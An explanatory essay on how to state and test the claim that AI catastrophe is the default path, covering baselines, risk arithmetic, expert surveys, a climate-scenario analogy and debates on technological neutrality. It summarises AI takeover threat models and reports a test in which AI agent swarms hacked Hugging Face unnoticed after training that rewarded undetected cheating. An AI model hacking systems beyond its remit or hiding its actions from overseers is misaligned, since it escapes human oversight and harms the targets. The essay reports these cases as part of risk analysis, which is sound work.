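# Is technological catastrophe the default path? How to judge the claim, and what optimism and pessimism do to AI policy

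## The dispute and the terms it uses

People have long argued, in philosophy and politics, about whether technology leads to disaster unless somebody steps in. By late 2026, most people who argue about this are thinking of artificial intelligence. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that does better than the best humans in nearly every field. Some researchers, including several inside those companies, think the attempt could well kill everyone. Others expect superintelligence to bring cures and wealth, and see regulation as the main threat to those benefits. Still others think the technology will arrive in much the same form whatever anybody thinks of it.

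Estimates of the probability of the worst outcome vary widely. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gave about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Pinker (2026), a sceptic of such scenarios, cites the blogger Scott Alexander's figures of between one in five and one in three in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debated the podcast host Prakash Narayanan, whose figure is "literally zero".

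Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some comes from people using the same words to mean different things, which is easier to clear up.

### Default path, baseline and intervention

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that a good future with superintelligence was possible but would probably require the whole industry to depart from the "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed but complained that Wang gave "no hint of what alternative he has in mind", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A reporter noted in The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* that Wang also did not say whether Meta's own approach was part of the path he was warning about. Both complaints are fair, because a path is only a default relative to something else, and Wang did not say what.

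The *default path* is what would happen if nobody took action beyond a stated baseline. The *baseline* is the set of laws, practices and expected responses that someone making a claim takes as given. An *intervention* is an action beyond the baseline that a government, a firm or the public takes to change the outcome.

Suppose a rented house has a slow leak in the roof, and the bedroom ceiling will collapse in January if nobody does anything. The landlord inspects the house every October and has always repaired what he found. The default path is a dry ceiling and a repair bill if the baseline includes his inspection, and a collapsed ceiling if it doesn't. A tenant who calls a roofer in August is intervening in either case. Two neighbours could therefore disagree about the default path while agreeing about the roof, the rain and the landlord.

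Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, specifies his baseline more carefully than most. In the lectures printed in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast as they can and in the easiest way. Quoting that figure without the condition misrepresents it as his overall forecast. With realistic policy responses, he hopes the chance would be much lower, but he gives no number and still calls the risk "exceptionally high". He adds that no such estimate, including his own, is based on a quantitative model or a set of comparable past cases.

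### Catastrophe, and three ways to get one

From here on, *catastrophe* means harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the collapse of major institutions. An *existential catastrophe* ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. Humanity could recover from other catastrophes, but not from an existential one.

The difference can decide what a piece of research shows. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing defenders of technological progress, discusses a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, examined ways that AI might cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war as a route because the world has too few operable warheads to kill everybody, though it has enough to kill hundreds of millions and perhaps billions. Ruling out extinction by this route therefore doesn't rule out the worst event in history. The article concludes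 that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. Not everyone will agree, because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good over the long run, worry particularly about those generations, as Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* explains.

"Catastrophe from current technology" is ambiguous in another way, because "current technology" can mean the products people use now or what developers are on course to build.

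Franzen, who has the products in mind, worries less about AI killing all of humanity than about "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and says the danger comes from the authoritarians who control the software. Today's models are already good enough for mass surveillance, automated warfare and the manipulation of opinion. The dangers include accidents as well as abuse. A system already in use in a hospital or a power grid might fail.

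Other people mean the result of continuing the present course of development, with systems that nobody has built yet. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025, is the best-known example. In one of its two endings, as Pinker retells it, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then releases biological weapons in mid-2030 that kill nearly everyone. Christiano's takeover is another example. In it, AI systems pursue their own goals and run what happens on Earth as humans do now, and any person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. This fear is about future systems, so the fact that today's chatbots have killed few people doesn't refute it, and even if it is sound, it doesn't show that today's chatbots are catastrophic.

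The remaining possibility is a slow loss of human influence without any single disaster. The owners of a family firm, for example, might hire clever managers, take their advice because it is good, and discover after twenty years that they can no longer follow the accounts, even though nobody has stolen anything. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that pursues just what people intended, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Wang's objection to a "handover" of society to AI concerns the same possibility.

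On the definition above, a quiet handover counts as a catastrophe if it is permanent and destroys humanity's prospects, and people will disagree about when that is so. Christiano counts a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody dies. Prakash Narayanan gives a 5% chance that every human body will be replaced by a silicon one by 2050, but still puts the chance of doom at zero. Someone with the same expectations who counted that replacement as doom would report 5%.

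The same event can also support two of these readings. During a test in 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software, without alerting any human. The writers in Breakthrough Journal attribute this to ordinary causes: training that had rewarded undetected cheating, impossible tasks, a badly secured test environment, and safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately switched off. Christiano and Wiblin see nearly the same sequence that a takeover attempt would follow, except that the agents did not come to treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The two accounts largely agree on what the agents did, but disagree on whether to group it with the accidents of existing systems or with early signs of where development is heading.

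### Outlook and steerability

*Technological optimism* is the expectation that technical progress, left largely free, does far more good than harm. *Technological pessimism* is the expectation that such progress leads to grave harm. For example, one parent gives a twelve-year-old a phone with no restrictions, expecting it to bring friendships and help with homework. The other parent expects a year of bad sleep, even though the two may agree about every feature of the phone.

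The words "left largely free" matter in both definitions. Someone who expects AI to bring great benefits because governments will regulate it well is not a technological optimist in this sense. Effective accelerationists are technological optimists who want faster, unrestricted AI development because they expect it to bring medical advances and higher living standards.

The *neutrality thesis* is the view that a technology has no values of its own and that good or harm comes only from its use. The usual example is a kitchen knife, which can be used to cut bread or to injure someone.

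*Technological determinism* combines two claims: that technology develops along a course people cannot much alter, and that it shapes society more than society shapes it. People often hold one with more confidence than the other. Miessler (2026), in *There Is Only One Technology*, makes a strong version of the first claim, arguing that AI became inevitable the moment somebody used twine to tie a chipped stone to a stick. The blogger keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, focuses more on the second, arguing that rice needs irrigation, and irrigation needs somebody to pay for it and control it, so one can predict a good deal about a society from knowing that it grows rice. One could accept this argument and still doubt the first claim, since people might have planted something else.

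*Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, in Technology and Society, points out that scholars of technology mostly reject determinism and hold that societies shape their tools. It contrasts this with the way almost every influential American who speaks about AI, including Senator Bernie Sanders, describes it as in some basic way out of control. Yet Sanders introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, which would be odd if he believed no one could stop it. People who call a technology "out of control" are often complaining that nobody is controlling it, and they may still think somebody could.

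Optimism and pessimism concern how good or bad the outcome is likely to be, while determinism concerns how far people can change it. The two questions are independent, but writers on all sides conflate them. Africanews's short guide to the camps describes accelerationists as believing in technology's "inevitability and its fundamental benefit", as though these were a single belief. In analysing a well-known essay by Mechanize, an automation start-up, keller separates the two claims and finds that the essay argues at length that technology determines social outcomes but spends only a paragraph and a half on the claim that the result will be very good. A rebuttal from the Cosmos Institute also lists "full automation is inevitable" and "full automation is desirable" as separate claims.

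The claims that an outcome is inevitable and that it is good tend to appear together because, if both are true, nobody has to defend having brought it about. Miessler says he likes his view because it takes guilt and blame out of the conversation.

A single probability hides the same confusion. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. Anna thinks the odds are even whatever anyone does. Ben thinks catastrophe is certain without an international treaty and impossible with one, and he gives the treaty an even chance. Write *T* for the treaty and *C* for catastrophe. Each of them gets the total from

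P(*C*) = P(*T*) × P(*C* given *T*) + P(no *T*) × P(*C* given no *T*).

If Anna also gives the treaty an even chance, her overall probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, and Ben's is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1. Both equal one half. The difference between the two conditional probabilities, which is 0 for Anna and 1 for Ben, is one measure of how steerable each thinks the outcome is, at least by treaty. A government that asked them only for their overall probabilities would learn nothing about whether to negotiate.

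### Four combinations

Cross the two questions and there are four positions to hold.

*Good and fixed.* In *The future of AI is already written*, Mechanize compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Mechanize expects this course to lead to full automation, and welcomes it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds the *open and steerable* view that the size of the risk depends on choices by developers and societies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

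One view is that catastrophe will happen unless people stop it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about AI, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) adds that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert it.

It is hard to find anyone in the present dispute who holds the *bad and fixed* position, perhaps because a person who was sure of it would have no policy to propose. The clearest statement of it is in fiction. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), which TeachPrivacy quotes in a post on digital technology, humans live underground and depend on a Machine that they built to do their will, but "we cannot make it do our will now". Winner's *Autonomous Technology* is a book-length study of technology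 out of control as a theme in political thought. Readers often attribute the position to the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who described modern technique as autonomous in *The Technological Society* (1954), but he rejected the charge of fatalism.

Newspapers label people by outlook without considering their views on steerability. Africanews puts Amodei among the "doomers" with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, because both warn of disaster. But Amodei runs a company that builds the technology and says that halting development is infeasible and undesirable, while MIRI's researchers think that building it with present methods would kill everyone.

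Steerability also comes in degrees, and someone can be a fatalist about whether a technology gets built but not about how fast or in what direction it develops. Amodei thinks that democracies cannot sensibly choose *whether* powerful AI gets built, only how and how fast. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan care most about direction. They see an "implicit technological determinism" in the industry's assumption that AI must replace human labour, and argue that it could develop to assist workers instead. Even Mechanize grants that barriers cause delay. So Mechanize and Amodei could agree that a government can slow AI down, and still disagree about whether the extra years would change the outcome.

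## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

Anyone who claims that AI leads to catastrophe by default has to specify the outcome, the time span, the baseline, and what counts as an intervention before others can check the claim. If one of these is missing, a defender of the claim can supply it afterwards to fit almost anything that happens.

### Four things to fix

Estimates can differ widely depending on the *outcome* they cover. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the May and June 2026 wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe by the same date that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median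 was 5% if AI advances rapidly and 1% if it advances slowly. Yet for the 272 experts in a study covered in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a loss of more than $100 billion, which a cyberattack could cause without killing anyone, was enough to count as a "catastrophe".

The *time span* matters because the same percentage implies a higher annual risk over a shorter period. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, as putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. In September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. If the risk stays the same from year to year, 10% a decade comes to 1 − 0.9², or 19%,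 over two decades, which is nearly twice the earlier figure.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also shows why it helps to define an *intervention* in advance. The Institute asked the panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released, and the rule it applied was in place before the suspension. Without such a rule, someone whose predicted catastrophe doesn't happen can credit any law passed in the meantime with preventing it.

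With a *baseline* added, the claim is clear enough that people who disagree with it know what they are disputing. A complete version might read: "If the laws in force on 1 December 2026 stay as they are, and no government limits the training of more capable models, there is at least a 30% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2050."

Even so, nobody may ever be able to score the claim. If a government does limit training, the "if" is false and the 30% is never tested. If no government does and nothing terrible happens, that outcome had a probability of up to 70% under the claim, so it doesn't prove the claim wrong. In practice, people have to check the reasons behind the number and what the same reasoning predicts for the next year or two.

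### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is *no response at all*. Nobody passes a law, firms don't change their practices when things go wrong, and the public carries on as before. This isolates the danger in the technology itself without requiring a prediction about politics, so it's a sensible place to begin when asking whether a problem needs any attention. But no such world exists. Even a company that cares only about profit will usually repair a product that is killing its customers, and assuming that it never would can make almost any technology look catastrophic.

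*Present policy frozen* is easier to define, since one can look up which laws are in force. It also suits the person who most needs the answer, a legislator deciding whether to add to those laws. But the definition has to specify whether it includes companies' voluntary promises and legal powers that have not yet taken effect. For example, when the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel, certain enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act were already law but would only take effect in August 2026. A freeze also becomes less believable the longer it lasts, since few people think that governments in 2050 will be applying the AI rules of 2026.

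The third candidate is *the response one would expect*. A person deciding whether to have children, or an insurer setting a premium, wants to know what will happen, and governments' likely behaviour is part of that. For a government the same baseline is treacherous. Suppose forecasters say that an epidemic will probably kill few people, and the health minister, reassured, cancels the vaccine order. The forecasters had assumed the order. (The reverse also occurs, when a warning sets off the response that stops it from coming true.)

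The best baseline for judging whether catastrophe is the default path is usually current policy, held fixed as of a stated date. It is close to the real world, and it leaves out the decision that the claim should inform. People can use another baseline if they say so and keep to it.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate researchers have already argued about this at length. Modellers developed a scenario called RCP8.5 (RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway"), in which greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. They meant it as a high-emissions scenario, but scientists and journalists widely described it as "business as usual". Hausfather (2019) pointed out in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* that this phrase suggests a likely result if society makes no concerted effort to cut emissions. By 2019, several researchers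 were criticising the scenario's assumptions, especially that coal use would expand dramatically.

In *Emissions*, a comment published in *Nature* in January 2020, Hausfather and Peters (2020) told their colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. The climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) replied the same day in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, arguing that this criticism of the business-as-usual story was itself misleading. He noted that Hausfather had argued a month earlier for about 3°C of warming under business as usual, compared with the 3–5°C typically cited from past projections by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Another climate scientist, Gavin Schmidt (2020), wrote in *BAU wow wow* that he was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", as the IPCC had suggested,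 but thought the change was "just not very substantive".

Schmidt is right that changing a scenario's label doesn't reduce warming, but it does change what a reader may conclude. A study that runs RCP8.5 and finds flooded cities shows what happens if emissions follow that path. Calling the path "business as usual" makes the same study look like a forecast. Hausfather and Peters therefore have the stronger argument about the label. Their argument doesn't settle how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause, and a lower path can still be dangerous.

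An unlikely scenario can still be useful. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) separated the question of whether RCP8.5 represents business as usual from the question of who can use it and for what. An engineer who wants to know whether a sea wall would survive a very bad century has good reason to test it against such a scenario, but shouldn't tell the town council to expect that scenario.

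A scenario's fit with past emissions doesn't settle the matter either. Some researchers defended RCP8.5 because total emissions so far had tracked it closely, and critics answered that newer, lower scenarios fitted better in the near term. But scenarios that nearly match for fifteen years can be far apart after eighty. Baselines also include the effects of earlier policy. Subsidies helped to make solar panels cheap, so even a path with no *further* climate policy now has less coal in it. Someone who overlooks those subsidies could look at the milder path and conclude that policy was never needed.

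### From default risk to forecast

The risk on a default path and the risk one actually expects are different numbers, and a short formula connects them. Let *d* be the risk of catastrophe without an adequate response, *r* the chance that such a response comes, and *s* the risk that remains after it. The overall forecast is then

*p* = (1 − *r*)*d* + *rs*.

This is the sum that gave Anna and Ben the same 50%, with an adequate response in place of their treaty. Suppose that *d* is 30%, *r* is 70% and *s* is 2%. Then

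*p* = 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.09 + 0.014 = 0.104,

or 10.4%. Almost nine tenths of that comes from the three-in-ten chance that nobody responds adequately. A government that made the response certain would bring the risk down to 2%. One that read "about 10%", felt reassured and dropped its plans would push the risk up to 30%. Every ten points added to *r* take 2.8 points off *p*.

Suppose instead that the risk is about 10% whatever anyone does, so that *d* and *s* are both 10%. The headline figure has hardly changed, but the response would not reduce the risk. The government should save its money or spend it on something else, such as helping any survivors. So a figure of about 10% can support either urgent regulation or none.

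We can also use the formula to infer a range for the default risk from a forecast. If a response doesn't make things worse, *d* must lie between *p* and *p*/(1 − *r*). Someone who forecasts a 10% chance of catastrophe and gives an adequate response a 50% chance must therefore put the default risk between 10% and 20%. If the same person thinks an adequate response is 90% likely, the range is 10% to 100%, and we can infer almost nothing about the default path from the forecast.

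An "adequate" response must be defined without mentioning its success, for example as a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. If "adequate" just means "enough to prevent the catastrophe", then *s* is zero by definition and we learn nothing about any actual policy. Responses also come in degrees, so *d* is an average over everything from total neglect to a law that falls just short. Some responses could backfire, as technological optimists often fear, which would make *s* larger than *d*.

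A less obvious problem is that governments may respond *because* the danger has become plain. Houses that fire engines visit burn down more often than other houses, because fire engines go where there are fires. Similarly, the futures in which governments crack down on AI may be the ones in which AI has turned out to be most dangerous. The formula is always correct as arithmetic if *d* and *s* are the risks in futures without and with a response. But a policymaker wants to know the risk in the *same* future with and without a response, which is harder to find out. These two pairs of numbers match only if the chance of a response doesn't depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be.

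### What published estimates measure

MIRI's researchers state their condition unusually clearly. Bensinger and colleagues report that MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" in "the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response". That is an estimate of *d*. They give no figure for *r* or *s*, so we can't calculate their *p*. Suppose somebody accepts a *d* of 90%, but thinks an aggressive response is 90% likely and would leave a risk of only 1%. This person's forecast is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 9.9%. MIRI's researchers are surely less hopeful than that, since they describe governments as "flat-footed". But MIRI's 90% doesn't have to conflict with somebody else's 10%, because the 10% may be an estimate of *p*.

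Ten per cent is the median answer in the latest of the best-known expert surveys, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The researchers invited people who had published in leading AI venues the year before. In 2022, 738 people from two conferences took part, and in 2023, 2,778 people from six venues did. The researchers gave randomly chosen groups different versions of many questions to see how much the wording mattered.

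The main question about extinction was how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the 1,321 people who received this version of the question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

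The results of the December 2024 survey did not come out until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main extinction question had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

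These surveys come closest to measuring *p*. The main question specifies an outcome but no date or baseline, so respondents have to guess what governments and companies will do and answer accordingly. Some may have assumed no new regulation and estimated *d* instead, but the results don't show whether they did. Grace and her colleagues did supply a baseline when they asked how soon machines would outperform people at every task. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

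The lack of a baseline also limits how the numbers can be used. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from the quartiles of the 2024 answers (1%, 10% and 25%) that the field can't agree on anything. A commenter on his article argues that some optimistic forecasters are probably assuming governments will ban or curb the technology, so their low numbers don't show that regulation is unnecessary. The respondents themselves didn't agree on a policy. When asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace.

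The exact figures deserve only modest trust. In 2023 respondents put a 50% chance on machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but on machines being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with samples that may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their own field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the framing of the extinction question may have slanted answers toward pessimism. The 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because those companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts draws on.

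One remedy is to write the baseline into the question. The organisers of a public event at Harvard more or less did this when they adapted the AI Impacts question and added a parenthesis about AI development going "unimpeded", which moves it towards *d*. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%. We can't tell how much the added word affected that figure, because people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not a random sample, the organisers offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the 2023 survey. A proper test would give both wordings to random halves of one group.

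Asking more respondents the old question doesn't help with this. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting it to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Giving the models more room to reason barely changed their estimates. The models learned from human writing, much of it about these same arguments, and the question still has no baseline. A newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, did set a date, 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, others thought the risk was low, and others thought nobody knew enough to say. But the definition they worked from doesn't mention policy.

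The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has the clearest outcome and dates, but its condition is about technology. For the death of more than a tenth of humanity from AI, the median expert gave these chances:

| | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. Each figure is a *p* for a world with that speed of progress, because the forecasters could expect any government response. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, so their low figures are compatible with a much higher *d*. The panel also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict a model's release by 2030, but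 that isn't an estimate of *r*, because holding back one model may be far from adequate.

An earlier tournament by the same institute produced an estimate of about 3% for the chance of extinction from AI this century, according to IDM. This *p* is for a narrower outcome than the 10% in the table, so the two aren't directly comparable.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of 272 experts, comes nearest to giving both *d* and *s*. Two groups at MIT ran it in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see how the others reasoned, and revise their own ratings over several rounds. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. With cost-effective countermeasures, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. So these experts thought that action would help but that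 considerable risk would remain. Because the bar for a catastrophe is low enough to include that $100 billion loss, the figures can't be used as the chance of millions of deaths. The experts also came mostly from outside the industry, with nine from frontier AI companies and 102 from universities.

### Common errors

*Shifting baselines* are the hardest error to spot, because each half of the argument can be sound. A pessimist shows that AI would be disastrous if nobody did anything, then says that we are heading for disaster. An optimist argues that the risk is small because governments will step in, then that governments needn't step in. The sign is a response that someone counts in one sentence and leaves out in the next. It helps to ask both of them whether their baseline includes last year's laws, and whether it includes next year's.

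*Unstated time spans* occur when a percentage is given without a date, or when the date changes in the retelling. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the next decade. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the body, but the summary at the top changes it to "this decade". In September 2026, little more than three years of the decade remained, so the summary made his estimate seem far more alarming than it was.

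*Conditional figures quoted as forecasts* are easy to recognise by their missing "if". "MIRI gives a 90% chance of extinction" leaves out the assumed policy response. "Experts expect a 10% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity this century" leaves out the condition that progress is rapid. If progress is slow, the same experts' median is 2%. Without its condition, that 10% also looks the same as the 10% from AI Impacts, which has no date and covers a permanent loss of human power in which nobody need die. A reader who saw both figures could easily think that one survey had confirmed the other.

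## Testing the argument that technology is neutral and outcomes depend on choices

A common reply to any claim that a technology leads to catastrophe is that technology is neutral and the outcome depends on what people choose to do with it. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can be used to build a house or to crush somebody's skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry pointed out that GPS, which began as a way to launch nuclear missiles, now helps deliver pizzas. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes both and remarks that people often assert neutrality as obvious but seldom argue for it.

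An *artifact* is a thing that people make to do a job, such as a bridge, a rifle or a computer program. Calling artifacts neutral could mean that

- they have no moral value (*no values*),
- they favour nobody's interests over anybody else's (*no favourites*), or
- they make no outcome more likely (*no tilt*).

Someone can hold some of these versions without the others. For example, they could deny that the steps in front of a town hall have values and still admit that the steps favour people who can walk. For catastrophe, *no tilt* matters most, because something can have no values and favour no one and still be dangerous, as an asteroid heading for Earth would be.

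### No values

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gives one of the fullest defenses of neutrality. In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), he claims that artifacts cannot have values. Heyndels condenses the argument into two premises. If artifacts had moral values, people could find those values by examining the artifacts, and people can't. It follows that artifacts have no moral values. Pitt invites his readers to look at the plans for a road bridge and point to the value. They will find an arrow with a height beside it, but that is just one of many numbers on the plans. On the bridge itself he sees bricks and stones, and he asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

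In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller (2021) objects that Pitt's definition of a value risks deciding in advance whether technology is neutral. Pitt defines a value as somebody's *endorsement* of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates action. Bridges don't endorse anything, so on that definition no bridge could have a value. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. He also argues that a value can be hard to see. For example, high bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from sleeping on it, but most other people don't notice this.

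Heyndels replies that a value can be hard to notice and still possible to find, so the bench doesn't refute the first premise. He rejects the second premise because an artifact is more than its physical matter. Nobody can tell from a list of a hammer's measurements whether it is broken, because the list doesn't include what the hammer is for. Engineers routinely work out what things are for. Someone who works out that a Dutch sea dike is there to protect people from floods has also found that it serves their safety.

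Under Miller's test, an artifact embodies a value if its function serves that value, it needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The last condition makes the test hard to pass. For example, the bars on the bench might be armrests for people who have trouble standing up.

Heyndels argues more convincingly than Pitt, but little about catastrophe depends on which of them is right. A biological weapon would kill just as many people even if Pitt is right that it has no values.

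### No favourites

Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argues that an object's design can settle a dispute about power before anyone uses it. His best-known example is about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Robert Moses built many of New York's roads and parks between the 1920s and the 1970s. According to his biographer, Robert Caro, Moses made these bridges too low for buses so that poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, would have trouble reaching his park at Jones Beach.

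The story is less well supported than its fame suggests. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls it "counterfactual" and traces it to two interviews in Caro's book, one with a planner speaking almost half a century after the event. Scholars who retold it described Moses as an architect and the parkways as the only roads to the beach. But buses could take plenty of other roads, and Black people were still almost absent from Jones Beach. Joerges also argues that all parkways of the time had low bridges, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. But the historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 of the original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period, and found that Moses's were substantially lower.

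Those measurements make it more likely that Moses wanted low bridges. They don't show that the bridges kept anyone away, since he also vetoed a railway extension to the beach, which could have had the same effect. Joerges's conclusion was more modest than his word "counterfactual" suggests. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), a reply to critics, he denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account.

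Winner has better examples. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who was fighting the iron moulders' union, installed moulding machines in his Chicago factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. Unskilled workers used them to make worse castings than before, at a higher cost. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, when they had served their purpose of destroying the union.

A technology can also favour some people without anyone intending it to. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that saved growers roughly $5 to $7 a ton compared with picking by hand. Each machine cost more than $50,000. If the saving doesn't account for that price, a grower had to harvest at least 7,000 tons to earn it back, which suited very large farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600, though output rose.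 By the late 1970s, the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two scholars who studied the dispute concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry.

The harvester's effects also depended on how Californians farmed. Farmers in cooperatives might have shared the machines. The historian Melvin Kranzberg expressed both points in his "first law" of 1986: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He meant that technologies often have consequences far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have different results in different circumstances. For example, rich countries banned the insecticide DDT because it harmed wildlife, while India went on using it against malaria. Pitt could accept that technology is neither good nor bad, but Kranzberg's claim that it isn't neutral either conflicts with *no favourites* and *no tilt*.

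Judging artifacts one at a time can hide these effects. A city designed around cars disadvantages everyone who can't drive, even though a single car favours nobody much. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, criticize philosophers for concentrating on single devices and their immediate effects while neglecting how technologies help determine what kind of politics is possible.

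### No tilt

People make tools to make some outcomes more likely, so a tool that didn't would be useless. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* notes that people have smothered relatives with pillows, but that guns are much more "biased toward killing people". In a post for IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher John Danaher discusses David Morrow's explanation that technologies aren't always neutral because they change how easy or hard it is for people to do various things.

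Suppose 10,000 people a year in a city are, for a few minutes, angry enough to kill. Perhaps one succeeds if they have only pillows to hand, and perhaps fifty do if they have loaded pistols. Each of the fifty deaths follows from somebody's choice, but the city has forty-nine more deaths because of the pistols.

A tool may also change what its owner wants to do. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that it was like becoming a superhero, and that sooner or later he would have pulled the trigger. Miller, who quotes him, carried an army rifle for about three years, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. The effect varies from person to person, but a gun makes killing easier for both of them.

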